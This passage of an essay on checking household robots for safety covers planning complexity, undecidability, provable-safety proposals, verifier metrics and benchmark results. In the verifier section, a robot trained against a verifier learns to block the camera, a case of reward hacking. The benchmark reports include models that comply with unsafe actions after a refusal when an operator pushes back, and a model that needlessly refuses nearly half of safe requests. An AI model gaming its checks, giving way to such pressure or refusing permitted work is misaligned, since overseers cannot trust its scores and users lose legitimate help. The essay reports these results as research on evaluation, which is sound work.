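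Turning back wouldn't have helped. From the middle of the dining room, returning to the kitchen and going through the study comes to 4 + 12 = 16, compared with 14 through the sunroom. The extra 6 came from leaving the kitchen by the wrong door, which no rule forbade. The software could have found the mistake only by comparing complete routes.

A planner that knows about the filter's limits, like SHARP, can make this comparison and choose the study. But proving that 12 is the lowest possible cost is harder than finding the route. The software can check that a plan is valid by stepping through it. To prove that the plan is the best, it has to show that every other plan breaks a rule, misses the goal or costs at least as much.

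Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that even deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether there is a plan below a given cost is just as hard. The difficulty comes from the number of possible states, which doubles with each yes-or-no fact in the model. A model with 20 facts has about a million states, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰.

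Those results assume that the robot knows the current state. If it can't see behind the sofa, it has to plan for every state it might be in, and its plan has to include a response to each possible observation. Five yes-or-no facts give 32 states but more than 4 billion sets of states. Ten yes-or-no observations can split one plan into 1,024 branches. Jussi Rintanen showed in 2004 that when a robot can observe only part of the state and its actions can have uncertain effects, deciding whether a plan exists can require time that grows as an exponential of an exponential. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that when actions and observations are probabilistic and the plan has no time limit, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan exceeds a given chance of success.

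These are worst cases, and many household errands are small enough to solve exactly. Software can also show that a plan is close to the best without comparing it with every other plan. In the example, the shortest route would have a length of 10 if the child were not there, so no safe route can be shorter than that. The route through the study is therefore at most 2 longer than the best safe route, and software can establish this in almost no computing time.

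But that result covers only the routes in the model and the costs the engineers chose. The person in the armchair might be happy to walk to the kitchen for the tea, or could call the child over and clear the dining room. Either might be better than any of the three routes. Engineers can add these options, but they can't list every option in a home, and somebody has to decide how to weigh a person's effort against the distance the robot drives.

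### What computability theory rules out

Some researchers argue, starting from the halting problem, that perfect checking would be impossible even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting a command to release a hot mug over someone's lap. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

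In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will hurt people. For any program, we could write a new one that first runs the original in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program hurts people only if the original stops, so the checker could solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such checker can exist. The proof assumes a definition of harm, so it would hold even if everyone agreed on one.

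Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reach a similar result through four versions of the trolley problem. In the first, the trolley will injure people whichever track it takes, so there is no right choice. In the second, a villain stands ready to switch the trolley towards some workers, and an agent who shoots her to save them can't foresee that she is about to change her mind. In the third, the agent doesn't know that rust has jammed the switch.

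The fourth version has no hidden facts or chance events. The villain, who claims to have reformed, delivers new control software for the switch, along with its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software never directs a trolley at the workers, and detain her otherwise. Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make the right choice for every such program.

The guard can't avoid the problem by accepting only programs that always finish quickly. The proof starts with any program *B* with a fixed input. A second program reads a message of *n* symbols, simulates the first *n* steps of *B* and then stops. It runs a harmful line only if *B* finishes within those *n* steps. Every run is short, but some message triggers the harmful line if and only if *B* eventually finishes. To clear the second program by testing, the guard would have to try infinitely many messages.

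So no general tool can determine from source code, for every possible planner, whether that planner would ever hand a child a hot mug. But a real robot has limited memory and can be in only a limited number of states, so an algorithm could in principle answer such questions about it. In practice, this helps only if the program is small. A single kilobyte of memory can be in about 10^2,466 states, far too many to search one by one.

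Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very small Turing machines, which are theoretical computers. They report that, for about 40 machines with only five working states, no one had been able to prove that the machine never stops. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for every five-state machine and had a computer check the proof. The problem has no general solution, but mathematicians could solve it for this limited class after decades of work. Engineers have an easier task because they can choose what to verify. A motion filter checks whether the robot can stop safely in the next half second, and its designers can write it so that this is easy to determine.

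Another reply is that a check can refuse whatever it cannot prove safe. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, not one that is right whenever it accepts. A checker that refuses everything meets that standard, but more useful ones accept only programs or plans in a form they can analyse.

A checker that judged arbitrary programs and never approved a harmful one would have to refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly refused only a finite number, somebody could list those as exceptions and obtain a perfect checker, which cannot exist. Robots deal with a much narrower range of plans, so engineers can keep false refusals down, but some harmless errands may still be too hard to prove safe.

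Refusing also has to be harmless. In the example from Englert and colleagues, a guard that detains the programmer until it finds a proof may imprison an innocent person forever. A tea robot standing in the kitchen with an empty gripper can refuse with little harm, but a care robot halfway through lifting someone out of bed can't just wait for a proof.

Englert and colleagues accept that the hard cases might be rare and artificial. They also recommend that makers of intelligent machines supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that verification works for restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but object that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. That objection is much weaker for a tea robot, whose owner loses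 little if engineers restrict its software. Undecidability is therefore probably this robot's smallest problem, since the lamp can pull the pitcher off the table even when an algorithm can decide every property that the check covers.

### Harm that comes later or from harmless parts

Motion filters already prevent one kind of delayed harm by keeping the robot out of inevitable collision states. Bajcsy and Fisac want to extend the same idea to conversation. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. A harmless-sounding instruction to take a bowl may lead her to microwave a metal one, so a safer answer would specify a microwave-safe bowl.

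A collision filter only has to look ahead until the robot has stopped, but the danger from the bowl depends on what the child does over the next few minutes. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that an AI system should be able to maintain safety for any conceivable human behaviour, including suitably pessimistic cases. But if the check guards against everything a child could do with a bowl, a spoon or a chair, the robot can hardly hand her anything. Bajcsy and Fisac recognise that very pessimistic assumptions make machines too cautious, and list finding the right level of pessimism as an open problem.

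RuleGraph checks for dangerous combinations within one request, but harmless requests made hours apart can also be dangerous together. Sinha and colleagues point out that someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. Suppose the robot mops the floor with bleach in the morning. In the afternoon, someone else asks it to clean the oven, and the nearest bottle contains ammonia. Each job may pass its check unless the robot keeps a record of the bleach still on the floor.

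A cupboard with 40 cleaning products contains 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A manufacturer could perhaps research all the pairs, but the danger of mixing them also depends on the amounts, the ventilation and how long ago somebody rinsed the floor. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every constraint that depends on meaning and context.

Small errors can accumulate too. Kim, Park and colleagues warn that a robot may appear competent at each step of a long task while hidden risk builds up. Suppose a rule allows the robot to put a mug down within 2 centimetres of where it picked it up. If the robot moves the mug four times while wiping the table, the mug can end up 8 centimetres closer to the edge without any move breaking the rule. A minimum distance from the edge would prevent this, however many times the robot moved the mug.

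Rules about the state of the home are therefore often better than rules about single steps. SARA shield can protect people indefinitely while checking only a fraction of a second ahead, because every movement it approves ends in a verified stop. A household version might require the robot to end each task with the home in a state that will stay harmless without the robot, with the stove off, hot drinks out of reach and the floor rinsed, so that it doesn't have to predict the whole afternoon.

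Somebody has to define which states are harmless. For a robot arm on a fixed base, "stationary" is a reasonable approximation. In a home, the definition depends on who lives there and changes as they do. For example, a step stool beside the kitchen counter may be harmless until a child learns to climb.

### Whose acceptance counts

Suppose the tea is ready, the route is clear and every speed is within its limit, but the person in the armchair is on the phone. Meng and Cruz (2026) argue in *Initiation Safety* that whether to approach or speak at all is a separate safety question, which they call initiation authorization. It covers a robot's first social action that is hard to take back, such as a greeting, a reach for an object or a step into someone's space. Many robots score how receptive a person seems and speak once the score passes a fixed threshold, even though looking at a robot doesn't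 mean agreeing to talk to it.

Meng and Cruz built an alternative on ARI, a humanoid robot. The robot starts with signals it can easily take back. It turns its head after brief eye contact, and its body if the person keeps paying attention. It may speak only if the score reaches the threshold and the person has responded to these signals. Operators can raise the threshold in places where the robot should be more reserved.

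Meng and Cruz replayed one recording from a doorway under both methods. The robot would have spoken after about 3 seconds with the fixed threshold alone and after about 10 with the new method. The replay shows that the software delays speech as intended, but not whether the person would have preferred the wait. Someone expecting tea might find the extra seven seconds rude. Meng and Cruz had proposed a study with participants but had not yet run it.

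They also leave open whether the user, the operator, the platform or a regulator should set the threshold, and better sensors can't settle that. Suppose a grandmother with poor hearing wants the robot to announce itself loudly before it approaches her, and the parents want silence because a baby is asleep in the same room. Both wishes are reasonable, but the robot can't satisfy both when it brings her tea.

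Acceptable behaviour also varies between people and changes over time. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* points out that there is no model of a "typical" human. It gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that must keep a person upright but otherwise stay out of the way, because too much help reduces the benefit of the therapy. The right amount of help depends on the patient and may change within a month. Sinha and colleagues add that a robot can feel unsafe without causing harm, for example because people can't predict how it will respond to a command. It could also make an offensive gesture while respecting every physical limit.

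A designer might respond by checking the procedure instead of the action. Software can verify that nobody has set a quiet period, that the person said yes when the robot asked, and that the permission has not expired, even though it can't prove that a visit is welcome. A household can also agree on whose wishes take priority. This would prevent many unwelcome actions, and the owner could inspect the record afterwards.

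But asking people interrupts them, and they sometimes say yes to be polite. A toddler can't give meaningful consent, and a visitor had no part in writing the household's rules. A rule that gives the parents priority settles what the robot should do about the sleeping baby, but the grandmother may still object. The check can show that the robot followed the agreed procedure, but not that everyone affected accepts what it did.

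### The case for provable safety

Some researchers think proof can do much more than it does in current robots. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI systems should run only if they come with a proof that they meet their specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical. People could therefore use a proof from a machine they don't trust, much as Sha's small verified routine lets a programmer use an unverified sorting program.

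*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model. This evidence may be a proof covering all inputs, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computation.

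Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions change. A model can cover situations that nobody has tested. For example, the proof behind SARA shield covers arm positions that never came up in its collision tests. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges built in the 1870s, about 25% of which collapsed within the decade. Deeper theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for modelling, but both figures come from counting collapsed bridges, not from a proof. A bridge also does the same job every day, while a home robot may get a request that nobody has made before.

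Critics object that a proof is about symbols and applies to a home only if three conditions hold. The model must include whatever could cause harm, the measurements that go into it must be accurate enough, and the robot in the home must match the one in the proof, down to its software version.

Some harms also depend on biology that nobody can model well enough to prove they won't happen. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal that he estimates would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. A robot would face a milder form of the same problem if it had to prove that a meal or a trace of cleaning fluid could not hurt a particular person. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop formally verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other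 work on AI safety.

Supporters can reply that a proof doesn't need an exact model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to over-approximate where feasible, by including every effect that could occur along with some that couldn't. If the specification holds for all of them, it also holds for the real one. Reachability filters already do this when they assume that a child could run in any direction. The method works less well for hazards that depend on what an object is and who receives it, because a robot that assumed any food might contain nuts and any guest might be allergic would have to stop serving food.

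The guarantee can instead be a probability, but then any doubt about the model has to count too. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm on an errand is at most 1 in a million if the model is adequate, and the chance that the model is inadequate for that errand is 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, harm follows whenever the model is inadequate. The overall limit is then

0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001

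or about 1 in 1,000. A proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change this. To justify a lower limit, engineers would need better evidence that the model is adequate, and much of that has to come from observing real robots.

In the trials of CORE with a four-legged robot, all four failures came from software without a proof, and none came from the filter, which had one. The supporters of provable safety are right that proof can make part of a robot very reliable. But nobody has shown how to extend the proof to everything in a home that can hurt someone, and the critics' doubts about that seem well founded.

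Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, and suggest using several specifications or world models to allow for uncertainty. They also say that society should ideally decide through collective deliberation how much risk to accept. A verifier can then test a system against that decision, but it can't show that the decision was right.

### How much a narrow operating domain restores

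Most of these arguments are weaker if engineers limit where the robot works and what it does. Tsai and colleagues mention narrowing the range of deployment as one way to exclude conditions the robot can't handle. If the tea robot may only carry one of three lidded mugs along one of four fixed routes to one of two side tables, it has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible deliveries. Software can compare all of them and prove which allowed delivery scores best on the planner's objective, and the adults in the home can discuss every one.

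| Restriction | What it makes easier | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only three lidded mugs | measuring safe tilt and braking limits for each mug | a lid cracks, or a guest fills a different mug |
| Four fixed routes | comparing every route and inspecting it for cords | someone moves a lamp |
| No food, medicine or cleaning products | avoiding allergies and dangerous mixtures | the drink itself is unsuitable for the person |
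| Deliveries only while the child is out | using a filter designed for adults | the child comes home early |

The last restriction removes many hazards, but the robot has to detect when it no longer holds. Bajcsy and Fisac describe an operating domain for aircraft collision avoidance that limits each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. An aircraft's construction helps enforce such limits, and a fence can enforce the limits on where a factory robot operates. At home, the robot can only estimate from its sensors whether the child is out. If she comes home while the robot is carrying tea, the robot needs a fallback that is safe around children, even though the rest of its safety case applies only when no children are present.

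People's behavior may also gradually move outside the domain. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* warns that people become less cautious around familiar machines and pass closer to obstacles. Engineers therefore have to keep testing whether the assumptions still hold in the home.

A narrow domain also removes much of the reason to buy a general-purpose robot. The owner will soon want it to do more than deliver tea in three mugs, and each new task can bring back problems that the restrictions removed. If the robot starts carrying medicine, for example, it may follow the same four routes at the same speed, but the engineers now have to consider who is asking for the tablets, what the dose is and whether the person has already taken it.

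## Measuring what the checks miss and deciding whether to deploy

Even in a narrow operating domain, some harmful actions will get past the checks. Before a robot goes into people's homes, its makers need to estimate how many, and somebody has to decide whether that number is low enough.

### From error rates to accidents

Suppose a robot proposes 2,000 actions a day and 1 in 1,000 of them would be harmful. Its check catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones.

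| | One robot | 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions proposed | 2 a day | 1,000 a day |
| False acceptances | one every 50 days | 10 a day |
| False refusals | about 20 a day | about 10,000 a day |

An owner could go weeks without a problem and conclude that the robot is safe, while the manufacturer's robots together take ten harmful actions a day. Engineers should do the calculation separately for each level of severity, because a few drops of tea on the carpet matter much less than a scald.

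Only about 2 of the robot's 22 daily refusals are justified, so the owner will probably look for ways around the check. A stricter check would catch more harmful actions but would usually refuse more harmless ones too. Improving the planner avoids this trade-off. If only 1 in 10,000 proposed actions were harmful, the same check would let a harmful one through every 500 days, with no extra refusals.

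A 99% catch rate is also optimistic for a check that has to interpret a situation. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes small guard models for household robots and reports a "Safe Precision" of 92.1% for one with 4 billion parameters, comparable to much larger commercial models. Precision normally means the share of actions classified as safe that really are safe, so it depends on the mix of actions in the test as well as on the model. If half the test actions were harmful and the model passed 90% of the harmless ones, it would have missed about 8% of the harmful ones. At that rate, the robot in the example would carry out a harmful action about once a week. The model also identified the specific hazard only 23.4% of the time, so its explanations may often do little to help a planner repair a plan.

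### Two checks with one camera

Adding a second check would greatly reduce false acceptances if its errors were independent of the first check's. For example, if a plan check and a motion filter each missed 1% of harmful actions, both would miss the same harmful action only 1 time in 10,000. The fleet would then have one false acceptance every ten days instead of ten a day.

Now suppose both checks rely on the same camera, and glare hides the child in 0.5% of the harmful cases. Both checks miss all of those. Each also misses about another 0.5% for unrelated reasons, so each still catches 99% when engineers test it alone. The share that both miss is

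0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005² ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. The fleet has five false acceptances a day, so the second check has halved the number instead of dividing it by a hundred. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. A third check using the same camera would hardly help, because it would miss the child in the glare too.

Engineers have to test the checks together to find such failures. Tsai and colleagues propose corrupting an estimate that several components share and recording whether the robot still ends up in a safe state. An engineer could delete the child from the tea robot's map, leave her in the simulated room, and see whether anything stops the wheels. A bumper or a separate laser scanner might stop them, but a single fault could disable both sensors if they share a power supply or a clock.

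### How long a clean record has to be

A robot that has never hurt anyone may just not have run for long enough. Suppose a group of robots runs for *n* hours without a harmful event, and such events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of a clean record is then e^(−λ*n*). To find the 95% upper bound on the rate, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*

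Under the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that robots cause less than one harmful event per million hours requires three million hours without one. Ten robots working eight hours a day would take about 103 years. A fleet of 500 would take just over two years, but by then the robots would already be in people's homes. If one harmful event happens, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

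The rule also applies to trials. The SARA shield researchers recorded 145 collisions with a pendulum, and none exceeded the energy limit. That result alone supports only the claim that fewer than about 2% of such collisions would exceed the limit. Any stronger claim has to rest on the proof and its assumptions.

The hours also have to come from conditions like those in which people will use the robot. Three million hours in homes without children would provide very little evidence about the risk to toddlers. A software update causes a similar problem, because the robot behaved differently before it. Engineers can still count some of the earlier hours if they can show that the update didn't affect the part that prevents the harm, which is easier when that part is a small, separate filter.

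### Cheap verdicts and credible ones

To count harmful actions, someone or something has to recognise them, and that judgement can also be wrong. *No Free Checker*, by Wan and colleagues, surveys roughly 150 methods that score a robot's behaviour, which it calls verifiers, and compares them on two properties. Availability covers how few resources a score takes, how early it arrives and how often the robot can get one. Credibility is how reliably a high score means the robot did the task well.

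People give the most direct judgements, but their time is expensive. Written rules take little computation to apply once the software has an estimate of the state of the world, and they can support proofs, but only if the rules and the estimate are right. A trained network can score every frame of a video but may be wrong about unfamiliar scenes. A robot's own uncertainty takes almost no computation to read, but the robot may be confident even when it is failing. In a survey, Wan and colleagues found that credibility generally falls as availability rises across these groups, but there are exceptions. A braking-distance test, for example, is both fast and credible as long as its measurements and brake model are accurate.

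How accurate a verifier must be depends on its use. Its errors partly average out when engineers use it to compare finished robots, but they matter more when it's used to train a robot. Suppose a verifier accepts a mug's placement unless the camera shows the mug hanging over the table's edge. An ordinary robot seldom blocks the camera's view at the wrong moment. But if training rewards the robot each time the verifier accepts, the robot may learn to put its gripper in front of the camera. The verifier would then be less accurate on the trained robot than it was before training.

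The evidence for this effect comes from language models, where researchers have measured how far training can push a score up before real performance starts to fall. Wan and colleagues argue that the same mechanism applies to robots but say nobody has measured it there. I think the argument is strong enough that engineers should keep at least one verifier out of training.

Repeated replanning can exploit a check's errors in a similar way. Suppose a check misses 1% of harmful plans, and a planner submits ten different harmful versions of the same plan. If the errors are independent, the chance that the check accepts at least one is

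1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

This is another reason to limit the number of repairs and to test the check together with its planner instead of on a fixed list of plans.

Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics for reporting a verifier's quality. Six apply when people use its score to choose between candidates:

- the number of independent runs behind each rate
- false acceptances and false refusals, counted separately
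- the kind of runs it judged, such as human demonstrations or the robot's own attempts
- agreement with human labels, and between two human labellers
- calibration, meaning whether runs that score 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time
- the change in its error rate on a different type of robot

A verifier's accuracy can depend a lot on the kind of run it checks. In one cited comparison, the same verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between videos from a generative model and recordings of the same tasks.

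The other three metrics apply when a robot trains against the verifier or when the verifier decides which actions may run. One is the change in its error rate over training, and another is the false acceptances that a deliberate search can find. The third compares the improvement according to the training verifier with the improvement according to a panel of verifiers that played no part in training:

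confirmed share = Δ_panel ÷ Δ_training

If a robot's score rises from 60 to 90 on the training verifier but only from 60 to 70 on the panel, a third of the gain appears on the panel. This comparison helps only if the panel doesn't miss the same errors as the training verifier.

### Are more capable robots safer?

Wan and colleagues write that benchmarks that measure safety separately from success agree that policies that complete more tasks are not safer. A policy here is a network that controls the robot. The results are more mixed in *SafeManip*, one of the main benchmarks. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used it to test seven policies in two simulators, on 50 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa365 and 40 tabletop tasks in LIBERO, with 50 runs of each task.

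They wrote ten rule templates in temporal logic. One, which resembles the tea robot's cloth rule, says that a gripper that has touched something contaminated must not touch a clean object until the gripper has been sanitised. Another requires a released object to settle without rolling or falling. The rules refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile", so engineers don't have to rewrite them for every object. The monitoring software resets each rule's automaton after a recovery so it can count repeated violations.

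A robot that does more has more chances to break a rule. Huang, Huynh and colleagues therefore divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied. A robot that drops 4 of 100 mugs has more violations than one that drops 2 of 10, but its violation rate is 4%, compared with 20%.

In LIBERO, the more successful policies were safer by this measure, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations. In RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that the more successful policies were less safe, but only five policies were tested and the result wasn't statistically significant. This evidence is enough to show that success is an unreliable guide to safety, but not that capable policies are more dangerous.

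For each policy, failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful runs. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, however, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 for all runs, so some robots were reaching the goal by unsafe means.

A robot can also look safe because it does nothing. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models on 200 simulated household tasks, each in five versions, in more than 23,000 runs. Models without training on these tasks broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs, but they completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. In at least half of the apparently safe runs, the model never touched a relevant object.

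The overall violation rate is the share of runs in which the robot touches something relevant, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it breaks a rule. For one model, π0.5, training on safe demonstrations changed both:

| | Touched a relevant object | Broke a rule, if it did | Broke a rule, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 54% | 22% |
| After training | 84% | 21% | 18% |

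After training, another model, SmolVLA, also broke rules less often once it had touched something, but it touched things so much more often that its overall violation rate rose from 17% to 37%. Comparing only the overall rates would miss this improvement and suggest that training had made SmolVLA less safe.

After training, the best model completed about 30% of tasks without breaking a rule. Each trained model broke a rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs. Two of the models each completed about 32% of tasks, but one broke a rule in 24% of its runs and the other in 18%.

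Tests of planners should likewise measure false acceptances and false refusals separately. *EmbodiSafety* tests reasoning models on 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 image-sequence tasks. A model has to choose a type of response, identify the hazard and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting everything right on 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequence tasks. In the single-image tasks, it never accepted a request that it should have refused, but it was needlessly restrictive on 49.2% of the requests it could safely have accepted. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, was needlessly restrictive on only 1.9% of the safe requests but accepted 18.0% of the harmful ones.

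*EmbodiSafety* then trained the smaller model on the paper's safety examples. On the sequence tasks, the model's harmful acceptances fell from 13.9% to zero, but its needless restrictions rose from 47.4% to 71.9%. These scores also depend on a language model that judges the answers. The best judge tested agreed with human experts on 93.7% of a sample of answers to single-image tasks, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

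### Answers in chat and actions on a robot

A model may give a safe answer in conversation but take the harmful action when it controls a robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests this with eleven tasks in which the request is ordinary and the danger is in the scene. In one, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Each task appears in six settings, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, and in every setting the model has the information that reveals the hazard.

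Across six models, the share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. Three models with openly available weights accounted for the increase:

| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe when controlling the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

The three closed models showed no measurable increase. Two OpenAI models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

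These figures include cases where the model refused and then complied. After a refusal, a scripted operator objected up to three times, for example by claiming responsibility for the decision, without giving new information about the hazard. Models complied after refusing about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. A plan check that never receives the operator's messages, such as RoboGuard, would not be exposed to this pressure.

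In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had identified the hazard before it acted. A separate check that acted on the model's warning might have prevented these failures, but better hazard recognition would not have. When models controlled the robot, though, their output didn't include the hazard in 32% of the unsafe episodes, so such a check would have missed those.

A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six leading models four openly unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. On three of the four, no model refused more than 5% of the time. One of the six, GPT-6 Astra, was also among the OpenAI models that did well in *SayDo*. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a manufacturer could easily advertise only the better one.

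None of these results shows how often a complete robot would do harm. Alt tested models without a separate plan check, and Peng and colleagues' monitor recorded violations without preventing them. Nearly every scene also contained a hazard, while most household actions don't involve one. The results are more useful for estimating how many harmful actions a check would have to catch. *LEASH* (2026) tested planners with safety gates on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. It reports that the gates and a shared safety policy lowered its main risk measure for every planner without reducing task success.

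### Tests that can expose a failure

A useful test changes one fact that should affect the robot's behaviour and keeps everything else the same. For the tea robot, engineers could use two identical mugs, one with hot tea and one with cold, and ask it to hand each to a child. It should refuse only the hot one. Engineers need both mugs because an overcautious robot that refuses both would pass a test with only the hot one, and a dangerous robot that hands over both would pass a test with only the cold one. Alt did the same by replacing the knife with a wooden spoon in a harmless version of the task.

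During testing, the robot must have only the sensors it will have in the home. Tsai and colleagues note that the OmniGibson simulator tracks temperature, but policies in a 2026 competition based on it received only colour images, depth readings and the robot's joint positions. If the two mugs look the same and the robot has no temperature sensor, no planner can pass both tests, and the engineers should add a sensor instead of retraining the planner.

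Engineers should also test whether a robot stays safe when they change details that shouldn't affect safety. Peng and colleagues kept the safety rules fixed and varied the colour of the target object, the wording of the request, the positions of objects and the room, one at a time. When they reworded the request, SmolVLA completed almost no tasks safely. A robot that passes only with the wording used in training isn't ready for a home.

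Most tests start in a clean room, but a household robot starts each task in the conditions left by the previous one. Tsai and colleagues therefore propose comparing tests that start fresh with tests that continue from an earlier task. For the cloth rule, they suggest using washable paint and measuring how much ends up on white fabric, instead of relying on the robot's record that the cloth is clean.

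The test should also continue after the robot finishes its task. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of household plans, on average 67% of the unsafe tasks involved a hazard only during the task, 19% only afterwards, and 14% both. A test that stopped when the task ended would have missed a hazard in about a third of them.

How engineers group the outcomes can change the conclusion. Suppose 100 test deliveries end like this:

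| Outcome | Deliveries |
|---|---|
| Tea delivered safely | 70 |
| Delivery abandoned for a good reason, tea put somewhere safe | 14 |
| Harmless delivery refused | 9 |
| Tester pressed the stop button | 5 |
| Tea spilled on someone | 2 |

A manufacturer could accurately say that 98% of deliveries ended without injury. But Tsai and colleagues want testers to report the five emergency stops as rescues, because the robot didn't prevent those accidents itself. Counted this way, the robot avoided harm on its own in 93 deliveries, including nine that it needlessly refused.

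Dangerous combinations are rare, so running ordinary deliveries is a slow way to find them. Tsai and colleagues propose a directed search in simulation. The software starts from a realistic delivery, changes something such as the child's position or the grip of the floor, and keeps the changes that bring the robot closer to causing harm. Suppose the robot normally stops 60 centimetres from the child, but 35 centimetres away on a damp floor. The software keeps the damp floor and has the child appear half a second later, which reduces the distance to 5 centimetres. A slightly heavier load might then cause a collision. The search should also record whether the robot still had a safe way to recover, since a run may end without harm just because nothing else went wrong.

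If such a search finds 40 collisions in 1,000 runs, that doesn't mean the robot has a 4% accident rate, because the software was looking for bad cases. To estimate the real rate, engineers would need to know how often damp floors, late appearances and heavy loads occur together in homes.

Simulation also predicts some outcomes better than others. Peng and colleagues ran three of their trained models in twelve matched conditions, with 30 runs of each in simulation and 30 on a physical arm. The correlation between results in simulation and on the arm was 0.91 for success rates and 0.88 for rates of safe success, but only 0.09 for violation rates. A violation in simulation could still show what might go wrong. For example, one model knocked over an object before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the arm. The measurements may explain part of the mismatch, because the scenes matched only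 approximately and a person judged the physical runs. *LEASH* also reports a "Human-Presence Gap" between its simulations and its physical robot.

Physical trials are therefore still necessary, and they should start with harmless substitutes. Tsai and colleagues suggest using water and a padded moving obstacle to find out when the robot can no longer stop without a collision or a spill. They caution against treating these measurements as direct evidence about injuries. For instance, if the robot spills 20 millilitres of water, testers can tell how much tea would land on someone, but not how badly it would burn them.

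### The case for release

In an assurance case, engineers set out a claim about safety, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. Its purpose is to let someone outside the team find the weak points. For the tea robot, the main claim might be that the risk of scalding anyone is below an agreed level in homes within the operating domain. Several smaller claims would support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
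|---|---|---|
| The base stops before it reaches a person | a proof for the motion filter, and brake tests on several floors | wet tiles, or a child hidden behind the sofa |
| The robot releases a hot mug only over a surface | tests of the plan check, and calibration of the temperature sensor | a glass table that the camera can't detect |
| The two checks rarely fail together | tests with a corrupted map, and a list of shared parts | an update that makes both rely on a new detector |
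| Owners don't bypass the checks | trials lasting several months in homes | 20 false refusals a day |

Tsai and colleagues add that such a claim should identify who can change or bypass a protection and how the robot can still recover.

A long document can also hide a weak argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An independent reviewer with the authority to block the release provides some protection against this, as does writing down, before testing starts, which results would count against the safety claim.

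A pilot can find common problems but can't support a claim about rare ones. If 20 robots work eight hours a day for 90 days, they work 14,400 hours in total. Even if they hurt no one in that time, by the rule of three the rate of harmful events could still be as high as one per 4,800 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 500 on the same schedule would average almost one harmful event a day.

Makers can start with tasks in which a failure does little harm. The first robots might carry only lukewarm drinks in lidded mugs, in homes without small children. Makers would learn from the same hours of use how often the robot drops or spills something, at little risk to anyone. If the results are good, they could allow hot drinks next and homes with small children later, with separate evidence for each step.

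Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on what would happen without the robot. If the person in the armchair has unsteady hands, she may be more likely to scald herself carrying her own tea than the robot is to scald her. But the child could be burned and gets none of the benefit. Even if the robot reduced total injuries, exposing the child to that risk might still be unfair.

### Watching the fleet

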